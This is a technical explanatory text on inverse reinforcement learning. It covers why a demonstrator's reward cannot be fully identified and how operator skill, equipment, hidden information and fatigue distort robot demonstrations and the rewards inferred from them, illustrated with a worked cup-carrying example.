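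Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), by Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), uses a discriminator that contains a reward term depending only on the state. After training, an engineer can extract this term and use it to train a new policy. The term matches the demonstrator's reward up to a constant if that reward also depends only on the state and the environment meets some further conditions, such as having no randomness. Ng and Russell's method, Bayesian IRL and maximum-entropy IRL also return reward functions, but whether any of these rewards is safe to reuse depends on how ambiguous the demonstrations were about the demonstrator's reward.

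### What a perfect demonstrator leaves open

An observer cannot work out a demonstrator's reward function even if the demonstrator never makes a mistake and the observer knows exactly what they would do in every state. One reason is that a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, including the demonstrator's. Another is that multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so a person who minds both distance and the laptop twice as much will take the same routes.

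Adding a constant to every reward also makes no difference in a task that never ends, because the person receives the constant whatever they do. It can matter if the task ends. Adding 1 for each unit of travel would cancel the penalty for moving the cup, unless the person kept receiving the 1 after putting the cup down.

The fourth change is harder to spot. Assign a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, and add

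γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. This is potential shaping. Over a whole trajectory, the amount that each step adds for arriving in a state cancels the amount the next step subtracts for leaving it. Only the potential of the starting state and, in a task that ends, the potential of the final state remain. If the final potential is zero, every trajectory from the same start changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

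In the cup example, suppose the left edge of the table is the halfway point of the long route and has a potential of 10, while everywhere else has a potential of 0. Moving from the start to the left edge used to earn −3, for three units of travel, and now earns −3 + 10 = 7. Moving from the edge to the destination now earns −3 − 10 = −13, so the total is still −6. Someone reading the new reward function would think that the person loved the left edge and hated leaving it, and no demonstration on this table could prove them wrong.

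Since the behaviour does not single out one reward function, several researchers compute the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function consistent with the observed behaviour under the stated assumptions. For an optimal demonstrator, the set contains the reward functions that make the demonstrator's policy optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) defines the set using occupancies. The occupancy d(s, a) is the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. The expected total reward is proportional to the sum of r(s, a) × d(s, a), so r belongs to the set if no achievable occupancy has a higher sum than the demonstrator's. The paper also requires the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1. This excludes the zero reward and fixes the scale, but a reward that is the same everywhere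 remains in the set. The paper extends the definition to demonstrators who fall short of the optimum by a limited amount.

The feasible set in the cup example is easy to draw if the penalty for a unit of travel, c, is also unknown. The long route has a total penalty of 6c and the short one 3c + w, so if a perfect demonstrator always goes around the laptop, w ≥ 3c. On a graph of c against w, this region is half of the plane. It contains the true values (c = 1, w = 5), as well as those of a person who cares about nothing (c = 0, w = 0) and a person who enjoys carrying the cup and doesn't care about the laptop (c = −1, w = 0).

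With β known to be 1, the rested, slightly error-prone demonstrator's log-odds of 2 mean that w − 3c = 2, which narrows the possible rewards to a single line on the graph. The zero reward is not on this line, because someone who cared about nothing would take each route half the time. The earlier answer of w = 5 was the point on the line where c = 1, so it relied on knowing the travel penalty in advance. Someone who does not mind distance (c = 0) and assigns a penalty of 2 to a crossing (w = 2) would make the same choices.

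Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved the general version of this comparison in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). An optimal policy determines the reward only up to changes that preserve the optimal actions, which form a very large family. A Boltzmann policy with a known β determines it up to potential shaping and changes that leave each action's average reward the same. A noisy demonstrator can reveal more than a perfect one because the frequency of an error shows how bad the error is. This advantage exists only if the noise has the assumed form, and Skalse and colleagues point out that real demonstrators are rarely perfectly optimal or perfectly Boltzmann.

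Cao and colleagues counted how much of the reward function remains undetermined when the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model. With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy gives k probabilities in each state, but they must add up to 1, so only k − 1 are independent. The policy therefore fixes n(k − 1) numbers and leaves n free. With 1,000 cup positions and four possible moves, the reward function has 4,000 numbers, and 1,000 of them remain undetermined even if the policy is known perfectly. The free numbers correspond to the values of the states. For any choice of these values, exactly one reward function produces both the values and the observed behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for continuous states and actions, where the reward is also free to vary in situations that never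 come up.

Cao and colleagues explain that an observer cannot tell from a person's choices whether the person likes an action itself or where it leads. Someone may move to the left edge, for example, for either reason.

### Watching the same person in different environments

An observer can separate the two by changing where the actions lead. Suppose the error-prone person also carries the cup across a second table, where the way around the laptop is 5 units long instead of 6. They go around 95 times in 100, which gives log-odds of about 3, so w − 2c = 3. The first table gave w − 3c = 2. Both equations hold only if c = 1 and w = 5.

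Cao and colleagues proved in general that an observer can determine a demonstrator's reward function up to a constant by seeing the demonstrator's policies for that reward in two environments that are different enough. A difference in discount factors can also suffice. "Different enough" means roughly that no shaping term could look the same in both environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that at least two candidate rewards remain if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment gives the same result as shaping it with another potential in the second. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops the same idea for two experts who share a reward function but act in different environments.

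The theorem assumes that the observer knows the policies exactly. With 100 trips on each table, the estimate of c could fall anywhere from about 0 to 2 by chance, because the second table differs from the first by only one unit. Cao and colleagues warn that the calculation magnifies estimation errors when the environments are too similar. A much longer or shorter detour would help more than another hundred trips on similar tables.

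Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity about a perfect demonstrator's reward function into a part that experiments can remove and a part that they cannot. Experiments cannot detect rescaling the reward or adding a constant to it, which Amin and Singh regard as only a change of units. The rest of the ambiguity comes from observing the demonstrator in too few environments. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may want only x, or it may also get some reward from a square y on the way. When the walls are moved so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent prefers y, which reveals that y is rewarding and how it compares with x.

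In the cup example, the observer can apply the same approach by varying the length of the detour. If w = 5 and c = 1, a perfect demonstrator accepts a detour of 4 extra units and refuses one of 6. The refusal gives the missing upper limit, which is that w is at most 6c. Further trials between 4 and 6 can bring the observer's estimate of w as close to 5c as they like, but can't determine c itself.

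Amin and Singh turned this into an algorithm for an experimenter who can make any action lead to any state. It first finds the agent's best and worst states by offering choices between pairs of states, with many pairs tested in each experiment. Then, for every other state, the agent can either stay there or accept a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the probability of getting the best state until the agent is indifferent, and that probability is the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of experiments grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, fewer than 30 experiments would be enough.

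Nobody has that much control over a kitchen, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can choose only from a fixed set of environments. They show that repeatedly choosing the environment guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions is nearly as good as the best possible plan. Even unlimited experiments cannot rule out a constant reward, because it makes every behaviour equally good and so fits whatever the agent does.

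### When the robot moves to a new setting

Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the robot stays in the setting where it learned. Skalse and colleagues compare how much ambiguity each kind of data leaves in the reward function with how much each use of the reward can tolerate. A robot that only needs an optimal policy for the same table can use any reward function with the right optimal policies, so the one that makes the left edge seem very valuable works as well as the true one.

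Now suppose someone fixes a screen to the table that stops the arm from moving left at the start. The robot stored the shaped reward it learned as a score for each state and action, so "move left from the start" still scores 7. Each push against the screen leaves the cup where it is and gives the robot another 7, so the best policy under the learned reward is to keep pushing forever. Under the person's own reward, each push would score −3, and the best policy would be to carry the cup over the laptop for a total of −8, since the screen blocks the other route.

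Potential shaping is considered safe because a 1999 proof shows that it preserves the optimal policies in every environment when the reward depends on the state the robot actually reaches. With the screen in place, the robot stays at the start, so the shaping term is 0 − 0 and the bonus disappears. But the stored score still includes the bonus for reaching the left edge, because the action led there when the robot learned the score.

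Letting the reward depend on the next state does not solve the problem in general. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an action has different consequences in the new environment, the learned reward for that action could take any value and still fit everything in the old one. If the cup never slipped during training, the data place no limit on the reward for a slip, and a robot that learned to value spilling coffee would have looked normal in training. This result depends on allowing rewards for particular outcomes. If rewards depend only on states and actions, they are less free to vary, but that freedom can still be enough to cause trouble, as in the screen example.

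Imitation can work with any reward function that fits the demonstrator's behaviour, but predicting what the demonstrator will do under changed conditions requires their actual reward function. Cao and colleagues explain this difference using the Lucas critique from economics. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a model fitted to people's past decisions will fail when a government changes its policy, because people will decide differently under the new rules.

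Engineers usually deal with this by restricting the rewards that the robot may consider. AIRL, for example, can restrict the reward to depend only on the state. In a simulated test, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a four-legged robot and then shrank and disabled two of its legs. The altered robot learned to move with a reward that depended only on the state, but not with one that also depended on actions. A short list of features is a stronger restriction. If the cup's reward can depend only on distance and laptop crossings, the robot cannot learn a preference for the left edge, and it will not push against the screen. But the list also rules out other explanations that fit the demonstrations, and one of those may be correct. If the person was steering around a colleague's chair, the robot will still attribute the whole detour to the laptop.

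## How skill, equipment and fatigue shape human demonstrations

A demonstration may include a detour that the person didn't want, because they hadn't mastered the controls or because delayed video made them overshoot and come back. Such a demonstration is suboptimal, meaning that it scores lower on the person's own objective than the best possible behaviour would. Even a set of excellent demonstrations can be hard to learn from, because the person may have acted on something the robot's sensors missed, or two people may have done the task equally well in conflicting ways.

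Some of the best evidence on these problems comes from *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), by the Maniformer team at AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker. The paper draws on records of more than 200,000 hours of data collection across over 20,000 tasks, but its experiments are much smaller, often with 30 trials per condition.

### Skill and practice

Novices fail more often than experts, and even their successes can make worse training data. Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, asked people to steer a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. Everyone first practised for at least ten minutes and until they had succeeded 20 times. In the next 100 trials, six novices succeeded 53% of the time on average, and four experts succeeded 90% of the time. The novices also moved the robot's wrist about 30% further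 and were less consistent from one trial to the next.

The researchers then trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations from each group. Policies trained on the experts' data completed the task within 20 seconds in 62% of attempts, compared with about 48% for policies trained on the novices' data. The gap remained even with failed demonstrations discarded, but its size is uncertain because so few people took part.

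Operators get much faster with practice. In the Maniformer study, six operators working from a flat screen successfully handled about 180 to 400 items per hour at first, and 790 to 1,030 after five to seven weeks. Novices tended to move one part of the robot at a time, whereas experienced operators overlapped the movements. According to *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026), most work on such differences between operators filters the recordings afterwards instead of helping people improve while they record.

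In 2021, researchers at the Stanford AI Lab published robomimic, a collection of tasks and demonstrations for comparing learning methods. For several tasks, six operators gave 50 demonstrations each, and the researchers classed two operators as worse, two as okay and two as better. They also collected 200 demonstrations per task from one proficient operator. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022) report in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* that policies trained on the proficient operator's demonstrations succeeded more often than policies trained on the larger set from the six operators.

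Offline reinforcement learning uses a score for each attempt to try to sort good moves from bad in a fixed set of recordings, without letting the robot practise. On recordings of half-trained software agents lifting a block, an algorithm called BCQ reached 91% success, compared with 65% for plain cloning. But on the six operators' demonstrations of moving a can, BCQ reached only 63%, while a cloned policy with a memory of earlier observations reached 100%. The tasks differ, so this is not a clean comparison, but human flaws seem harder for these algorithms to detect than those of a half-trained agent.

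Memory helped most when several people supplied the data. On a task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, it added about 5 percentage points with one operator's demonstrations and about 25 with demonstrations from several people. The Stanford researchers point out that people's actions also depend on things other than what they currently see, such as what they have just done and which control device they are holding.

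### Different ways of doing the same task

Some of the trouble with mixed data comes from differences in style rather than skill. In a similar task with a round nut, Gandhi and colleagues found that one operator moved the gripper across the table and then down to the nut, while another moved it down and then across. Neither way is wrong, and people hardly notice choosing between them.

Adding a few demonstrations in a conflicting style can nonetheless make a policy much worse. Gandhi and colleagues used 25 demonstrations from a proficient operator to train a policy to put a hammer in a drawer, and it succeeded 25% of the time. Adding five demonstrations from a second person raised this to 38%, but adding five from a third person instead cut it to 4%. On the square nut task, another 50 demonstrations from the original operator raised success from 39% to 54%, while 50 from the least compatible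 operator lowered it to 27%. Some of these operators may also have been less skilled, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of style, but it does show that adding successful demonstrations can make a policy worse.

### Movements that come from the equipment

The easiest way to see the effect of equipment is to give the same person different controls. For the policies they trained, Li and colleagues used one demonstrator, who had practised equally with each device. Hand guidance produced more consistent movements on the drawer and glass tasks than the virtual-reality handset or the joystick-like controller did, and the resulting policies succeeded more often. The devices also make different movements easier. A joystick, for example, makes it easy to move in straight lines, so straight lines in a recording may be due more to the joystick than to the person.

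The robot's body also affects the quality of demonstrations. *ImMimic* (2025) reports that when two robot hands with fingers were teleoperated in a hammer task, at most 30% of the demonstrations succeeded, and the resulting policies succeeded at most 20% of the time. Two simpler grippers had higher success rates on both measures. The Maniformer team analysed computer models of 25 two-armed robots and found that an arm can often reach a position without being able to approach it from the angle the task requires. The operator then has to shift the robot's body or try another approach, and the recording includes the extra movement.

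Awkward controls also add time. The team asked operators to pick something up from the floor and put it on a table behind the robot. The median time was 35.7 seconds when operators used hand controllers to steer every part of the robot in turn, and 16.7 seconds when a headset steered the base and head and software moved the waist. Delay had an even larger effect in a simulated test with a 2 cm target. Operators needed about 13 seconds to reach the target without added delay, 26 seconds with 0.2 seconds added, and 62 seconds with 0.8 seconds added. With the delay, they noticed each overshoot only after it had happened, then waited for the picture to catch up before correcting it.

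To find out how much of this wasted movement a robot learns, the team trained four versions of π0.5 on a task in which the right arm moves a block and then the left arm does the same. Each version learned from 100 demonstrations, of which 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% contained pauses and detours. On average, the wrist travelled 33% further in these flawed demonstrations than in the clean ones, and the joints had about 1.8 times as much jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

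| Flawed share | Wrist path, demonstrations | Wrist path, robot | Jerk, demonstrations (rad/s³) | Jerk, robot (rad/s³) | Robot's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 m | 0.94 m | 3.29 | 3.23 | 25.3 s |
| 20% | 0.88 m | 0.97 m | 3.82 | 3.28 | 28.6 s |
| 50% | 0.97 m | 1.06 m | 4.73 | 3.98 | 29.5 s |
| 80% | 1.04 m | 1.13 m | 5.46 | 4.21 | 32.6 s |

Between the top and bottom rows, the average demonstrated path grew by 21.5 cm and the robot's path by 19.4 cm, so the policy reproduced about 90% of the added distance. It reproduced only about 45% of the added jerk, which means it smoothed out many of the jolts but still took a longer path. The robot also took 29% longer to finish.

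The robot's path grew longer roughly in step with the share of flawed demonstrations, so even a habit found in a minority of recordings can affect the policy. The averages do not show whether the robot made a small detour every time or a large one occasionally. The number of pauses was less predictable and did not rise steadily with the share of flawed demonstrations. A developer who checked only whether each demonstration succeeded could have missed both the detours and the pauses, because the arm can still deliver the block after taking an indirect path.

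The experiment covers one task, one model and one way of representing actions, and the team warns that some results rest on a single training run. The paper does not explain how the flawed demonstrations were made. It attributes such movements to limited reach, awkward controls and lag, not to tired operators, so the 90% figure does not measure the share of a tired person's detours that a robot would copy.

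Equipment can also record a perfect movement incorrectly. If a joint sensor is a few degrees off, the recorded angles describe a posture the arm never took. The team simulated this by adding fixed errors to the joint readings in demonstrations of handing over a test tube and inserting it in a rack. A policy trained on 25 clean and 75 altered demonstrations succeeded in 67% of attempts at the precise part of the task, about as often as one trained on 100 clean ones. Without any clean demonstrations, success fell to 27%, or to 20% when the errors averaged zero across the data. When the robot performing the task had the calibration error, all 30 attempts failed.

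### What the person knows and the robot cannot see

A recording may also leave out a demonstrator's good reason for a movement. The Maniformer team tested this with a task in which the robot had to pick up a block with the nearer hand, but the block started outside its field of view. The team collected three sets of demonstrations.

In one set of demonstrations, the operator stood in the room, saw the block and reached straight for it. In another, the operator had only the robot's view but already knew where the block was, and also reached straight for it. In the last, the operator made the robot lean over and look before choosing a hand. The team then tested each trained policy over 30 attempts.

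| How the operator found the block | Correct hand | Block picked up and placed |
|---|---|---|
| Saw it directly | 50% | 33% |
| Knew its position in advance | 53% | 40% |
| Made the robot look first | 100% | 60% |

The first two policies did no better than guessing, which would pick the correct hand half the time, so they had learned nothing useful about which hand to use. More demonstrations of the same kind would not have helped, because nothing in the images before the choice could explain the choice. Giving the operator the robot's view was not enough either, because the operator could still act on prior knowledge.

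Leaning over to look lengthens the movement, so a crude filter for wasted motion might have removed the demonstrations that worked. The team recommends keeping movements that gather information and cutting those that only compensate for the equipment. Telling them apart requires knowing why the person moved, which can't be determined from the path alone.

The 19-number state in the cup example has the same gap. If a person took the long route only when the cup was nearly full, the robot would see them switch routes for no apparent reason.

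What an operator sees can also change how useful their demonstrations are to a particular policy. Yamaguchi and colleagues showed one group of novices the robot hand's real shape, which hid part of the scene. Two other groups saw only dots at the hand's joints and fingertips, which lit up near the mug. One of these groups saw all the dots coloured, and the other saw only those on the thumb and index finger coloured. This last group succeeded in 441 of 600 trials, compared with 352 for the group with all the dots coloured and 320 for the group that saw the real hand.

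The researchers then trained two kinds of policy on 100 successful demonstrations from each group. One kind received a three-dimensional scan of the scene and the robot's joint readings, and the other received the positions of the dots and two points on the mug. Among the three novice groups, the thumb-and-finger group's data gave the worst results with the scan, at 46% success within 20 seconds, but the best with the dots, at 57%.

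This suggests that the operator's display and the robot's input should suit each other. But the lead at 57% was only one percentage point, each group had six people, and the group with all the dots coloured gained nothing when the policy received the dots. Showing people the same information that the robot gets is evidently not enough, and the way the display presents it also matters.

### Fatigue

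Operators often repeat a task for far longer than the participants in these experiments. Fernando Flores, who works for the San Francisco start-up Encord, can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee (Los Angeles Times, 2026; also published in the Miami Herald as *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*). After each attempt he empties the mug back into the pot and starts again, hundreds of times. He said the repetition can cause some discomfort.

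Flores deletes the record of any attempt that ends in a spill. If he spilled more when he was tired, buyers of the data would not see the extra spills, but they would still receive successful attempts that had become slower or less careful.

The evidence on how fatigue affects demonstrations is indirect. Nobody seems to have published a study that records operators through a shift and compares a policy trained on their early demonstrations with one trained on their late ones. There also seems to be no published comparison of the rewards inferred from early and late demonstrations.

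The Maniformer team timed how long operators used different displays before they reported discomfort. The average was 62 minutes with a flat screen, 63 with a 3D screen and 19 with a virtual-reality headset. There were only nine sessions per display, and the team excluded two short sessions for the 3D screen and two for the headset. Including them would lower those averages to about 54 and 16 minutes, and the headset's would still be by far the shortest. The team did not measure whether the demonstrations got worse before or after operators became uncomfortable.

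*Quantitative Physical Ergonomics Assessment of Teleoperation Interfaces* (2021) points out that ergonomics research on teleoperation has paid more attention to mental workload than to physical strain. *Assessment of Physical Fatigue in Robot Teleoperation during Complex Motion Coordination Tasks*, by Mbanisi, Valiton and colleagues, proposes attaching muscle sensors to ten people while they steer a humanoid robot through laundry and grocery tasks, but it has no results. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), a study of long-distance teleoperation, reported mental demand rose by about 15% in the second session, but overall workload was low, and the researchers only suggest that longer use might become tiring.

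*Performance metrics outperform physiological indicators in robotic teleoperation workload assessment* reports an experiment in which operators did a memory task while steering a robot arm. They moved the arm about 15% more slowly with the hardest version of the task than with the easiest, but the number of unwanted contacts did not change significantly. Multitasking is different from fatigue, but the result shows how strain could alter a demonstration without producing an obvious mistake.

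Studies without robots give better evidence that fatigue itself changes movement. In *Fatigue, induced via repetitive upper-limb motor tasks, influences trunk and shoulder kinematics*, Dupuis, Sole and colleagues (2021) found that after tiring their arms, people moved their shoulders and trunk differently when reaching for targets in virtual reality. In *The effects of operating height and the passage of time*, a study of repetitive precise handwork, shoulder fatigue increased over time and accuracy fell, although the researchers caution that several other factors could have contributed. *FieldGen* (2025) asserts, without measuring it, that tired teleoperators settle into stereotyped movements, which would leave a policy with less variety to learn from.

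Fatigue may also change what a person is willing to do. In *Neural mechanisms underlying the effects of physical fatigue on effort-based choice*, Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2020) had 20 people choose between squeezing a handgrip with moderate effort and taking a gamble with equal chances of having to squeeze harder or not at all. The participants chose while rested, and again between rounds of squeezing that kept them exhausted.

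The researchers modelled how unpleasant an effort is as the effort raised to a power ρ, so a higher ρ makes hard efforts disproportionately unpleasant. The average ρ rose from 1.39 when people were rested to 1.88 when they were tired. An even chance of effort 80 or no effort is as unpleasant as a certain effort of about 49 with the rested value, and about 55 with the tired value. Five of the 20 people changed in the opposite direction, but a control group that did no exhausting work showed no significant change.

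Hogan and colleagues also estimated how random the choices were, which β describes in the Boltzmann model, and found no significant change. A study of 20 people could have missed a modest change, and squeezing a handgrip to exhaustion is more strenuous than moving a joystick. But a smaller pilot experiment, *The Impact of Cognitive and Physical Effort Exertion on Physical Effort Decisions*, also found that people gave more weight to effort after physical exertion.

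A tired person steering the cup might move it over the laptop more often because they choose less reliably, or because three extra units of travel have become more of a burden. In the second case, their trade-off has changed, and a robot that treated all the extra crossings as errors would misread what they want.

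## How a flawed demonstrator misleads the learned reward

An IRL algorithm cannot observe whether a demonstrator did what they wanted or tried to do something else and failed. The Boltzmann model assumes that people choose better options more often, so the algorithm infers that a demonstrator values the options they choose often. Kim and colleagues point out that the usual fitting method, which looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely, tends to assign high rewards to frequent behavior even when it was not the best choice. Errors in random directions do limited harm because the model already allows for some. But an error that repeats in the same direction can make a worse option the most frequent one, and the algorithm then infers that the demonstrator prefers it.

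### A tired person at the controls

In the cup example, the true w is 5, and a rested person with β = 1 takes the long route 88% of the time. Suppose the person has been steering for hours, but the algorithm still assumes that β is 1 and that each unit of travel lowers the reward by 1.

Fatigue might only make the person's choices less reliable, so that β falls to 0.25. The long route is still better by 2, but the log-odds of taking it are now 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so the person takes it 62% of the time. The algorithm still uses β = 1, so it sets w − 3 equal to 0.5 and infers w = 3.5. This is too low but still above 3, so the robot goes around the laptop every time. It does better than the person who taught it, who went over the laptop on 38% of trips. The underestimate would matter on a table where the detour was 4 units longer than the direct route instead of 3. The person would still want the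 robot to go around the laptop, but it would go over.

Fatigue might instead leave β at 1 but make steering an effort, so that every unit of travel feels twice as bad (a figure invented for this example). The long route now feels like −12 and the short one like −6 − 5 = −11. The person takes the long route only 27% of the time, which gives log-odds of −1. The algorithm therefore infers w = 2, and the robot goes over the laptop on every trip.

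| Demonstrator | Takes the long route | Inferred w | Robot's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 88% | 5 | Always around |
| Tired, chooses less reliably | 62% | 3.5 | Always around |
| Tired, distance feels twice as costly | 27% | 2 | Always over |

The last person did prefer the short route while they were steering, but only because steering the cup along the long route took extra effort. A robot that carries the cup by itself spares them that effort. By the standard they apply when rested, each crossing has a penalty of 8, and the long route would have had a penalty of 6.

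This demonstrator still went around the laptop on about a quarter of their trips, and a cloned policy that matched those frequencies would too. The robot with the inferred reward never does, because it follows the best policy it finds under that reward on every trip. This would remove a rested demonstrator's lapses, but here it removes the good trips, and the robot repeats the lapse every time.

A real dataset would probably mix rested and tired demonstrations. If a quarter come from the tired demonstrator, whose distance cost has doubled, the overall share of long routes is 73% and the inferred w is about 4. If half do, w is about 3.3. When about 62% of the demonstrations are tired, the two routes become equally common and the inferred w falls below 3. Raising the tired share from 60% to 65% switches the robot from always going around to always going over, but it only lowers the share of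 long routes in the data from 51% to 48%, a difference that an engineer looking through the recordings would be unlikely to notice.

More demonstrations from the tired person make the algorithm surer of the wrong answer. In the earlier example, where w could be 1, 5 or 9, ten trips (seven over the laptop and three around it) multiply the odds of w = 1 against the true value of 5 by about 3,000. If w is not restricted to those three values, 100 trips give an estimate of 2, plus or minus about 0.4. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of biased users of AI systems, observes that researchers working on imperfect demonstrators tend to treat their errors as temporary and expect more data to clear them up. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers people whose behaviour fits a reward slightly different from their own, and finds that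 "no amount of demonstrations removes this bias."

Testing the model on new recordings does not reveal the problem either. A Boltzmann model with w = 2 predicts that the person will take the long route 27% of the time, which is exactly how often they take it on tired days.

Adjusting β cannot recover the right w from tired demonstrations alone. For any positive β, an option that someone chooses less than half the time must have the lower value, so the inferred w stays below 3. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β from one response to the next, instead of using a single β, when people judge the answers of language models. A low β gives doubtful judgements less weight. This could help with the cup if the rested demonstrations had the higher β.

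An algorithm that accounts for the doubled effort can recover w = 5 by comparing −12 with −6 − w and setting w − 6 equal to −1. It then has to plan the robot's own trips with the ordinary distance cost of 1. The multiplier does not have to be exact. If the algorithm assumes that effort multiplies the cost of distance by m, it infers w = 3m − 1, and the robot goes around whenever m is more than about 1.33. Assuming m = 1.5 gives w = 3.5, which is a poor estimate but good enough for this table. In a mixed dataset, though, someone also has to label which demonstrations were given while tired.

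Watching the person at a second table helps when fatigue makes their choices more random, but not when it makes distance feel worse. The way around on the earlier second table is 5 units long, which gives the algorithm a second equation, so it can work out both w and the penalty c for a unit of travel. If β has fallen to 0.25, the algorithm gets w − 3c = 0.5 from the first table and w − 2c = 0.75 from the second, so c = 0.25 and w = 1.25. Both are a quarter of their true values, and a crossing is still as bad as five units of travel, so the robot will choose correctly on any table. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point in general terms: a wrong level of randomness merely rescales the reward. If fatigue instead makes distance feel twice as bad, the equations are w − 3c = −1 and w − 2c = 1, which give c = 2 and w = 5. These values describe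 the tired person's trade-off perfectly, so the robot still carries coffee over the laptop on the first table.

### Mistakes that look like preferences

Fatigue is a fairly mild case because a supervisor could at least note the time of day. People also act on false beliefs, give in to temptation and put things off. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes they could quit. A model may predict the smoking very well but fail to identify what the person values.

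They modeled such people using hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k sets how impatient the person is. Someone who discounts like this may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When day 30 comes, they change their mind and want the $100. A "naive" person does not foresee this change, while a "sophisticated" one does and may plan around it.

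The test scenes were walks through a small grid of streets with places to eat. A naive walker sets out for the vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. A sophisticated walker with the same tastes takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop. Given a walk, the algorithm computes probabilities for combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and random error, instead of attributing every unexpected choice to random error.

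In the most telling scene, a walker goes to the donut shop on two outings and the café on one. A model that leaves out temptation infers that the walker prefers donuts and treats the café trip as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that the walker prefers the café, largely because they took the long way round to get there. When 50 people judged the same three outings, 54% (±7 points) chose the café. This near-even split shows that people do not simply equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one. It doesn't show that the café is the right answer, since the walker is fictional, and Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard than human opinion.

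Ignorance also makes it harder to infer what the walker wants. In another version, the noodle shop is closed, and the walker who took the long way to the café may have been heading for noodles without knowing the shop was closed. When participants explained such walks in their own words, with no information about the walker's tastes or knowledge, they suggested false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation.

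In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans extended the argument to longer stretches of behaviour. In their example, Alice has nine days to write a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1, finishing gives her an unknown reward R, and finishing later is very slightly worse than finishing early. A fully rational person would therefore do the work on the first day or never. Alice waits until the last day, as many people do with things they care about.

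Two versions of IRL were used to infer R from her choices. After six days of waiting, the version that allows only for random error wrongly assigned a very high probability to R being less than 1, meaning that the paper wasn't worth the trouble to her. When she finally wrote it, this version attributed her choices mostly to noise, so after nine days of observation its estimate of R was roughly back where it had started. The version that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to R being less than 1.

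Accurate prediction is weak evidence that an inferred reward is right. Steinhardt and Evans give another example, in which someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boredom predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but a few small errors about how the work leads to the goal would make it less accurate than the first model. Steinhardt and Evans anticipate the reply that the details of the behaviour would reveal the goal, since people studying for an exam do not read the way people read for pleasure. They accept that this is reasonable, but note that in language modelling, simple models of word sequences had predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure.

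An algorithm can also be wrong about what the person was able to do. If a faulty joystick would not steer left, the person would carry the cup over the laptop on all 100 trips. If the algorithm treated the long route as available, it would estimate w to be as low as its settings allowed. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this kind of error, in which the learner has the wrong list of options. They concluded that the results can be catastrophic, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

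### How accurate the model of the person has to be

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so much depends on whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate. They assumed unlimited data, so that any error in the inferred reward would come from the model of the person.

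Suppose the person takes every action at least occasionally. An algorithm that assumes the Boltzmann model is then guaranteed to find a reward with the right optimal policies if and only if, in every state, the best actions are the ones the person takes most often. The person's behaviour can otherwise depart from the Boltzmann formula in any way. This explains the results in the cup example. The unreliable person still took the long route more often than the short one, the person with the doubled distance cost did not, and the robot's choice in the mixed data flipped where the two routes became equally common.

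The guarantee covers only which policies are optimal in the setting where the demonstrations took place. If an engineer wants a reward that ranks every policy correctly, including the mediocre ones that a robot with limited abilities might have to choose between, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β. The maximum causal entropy model tolerates only a wrong weight on randomness, and the assumption that people are optimal tolerates no error.

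None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong assumptions about what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate found the sensitivity to the discount factor surprising, because engineers often choose it rather arbitrarily. In 2022 they still thought a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct policies.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied the size of the errors and came to a more hopeful view, but their first theorem is discouraging. They measured the error in the model of the person by KL divergence, which is 0 when the model predicts the person's choices exactly and grows as its predictions get worse. The theorem shows that for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, one can construct a hypothetical person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but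 whose reward the algorithm gets badly wrong.

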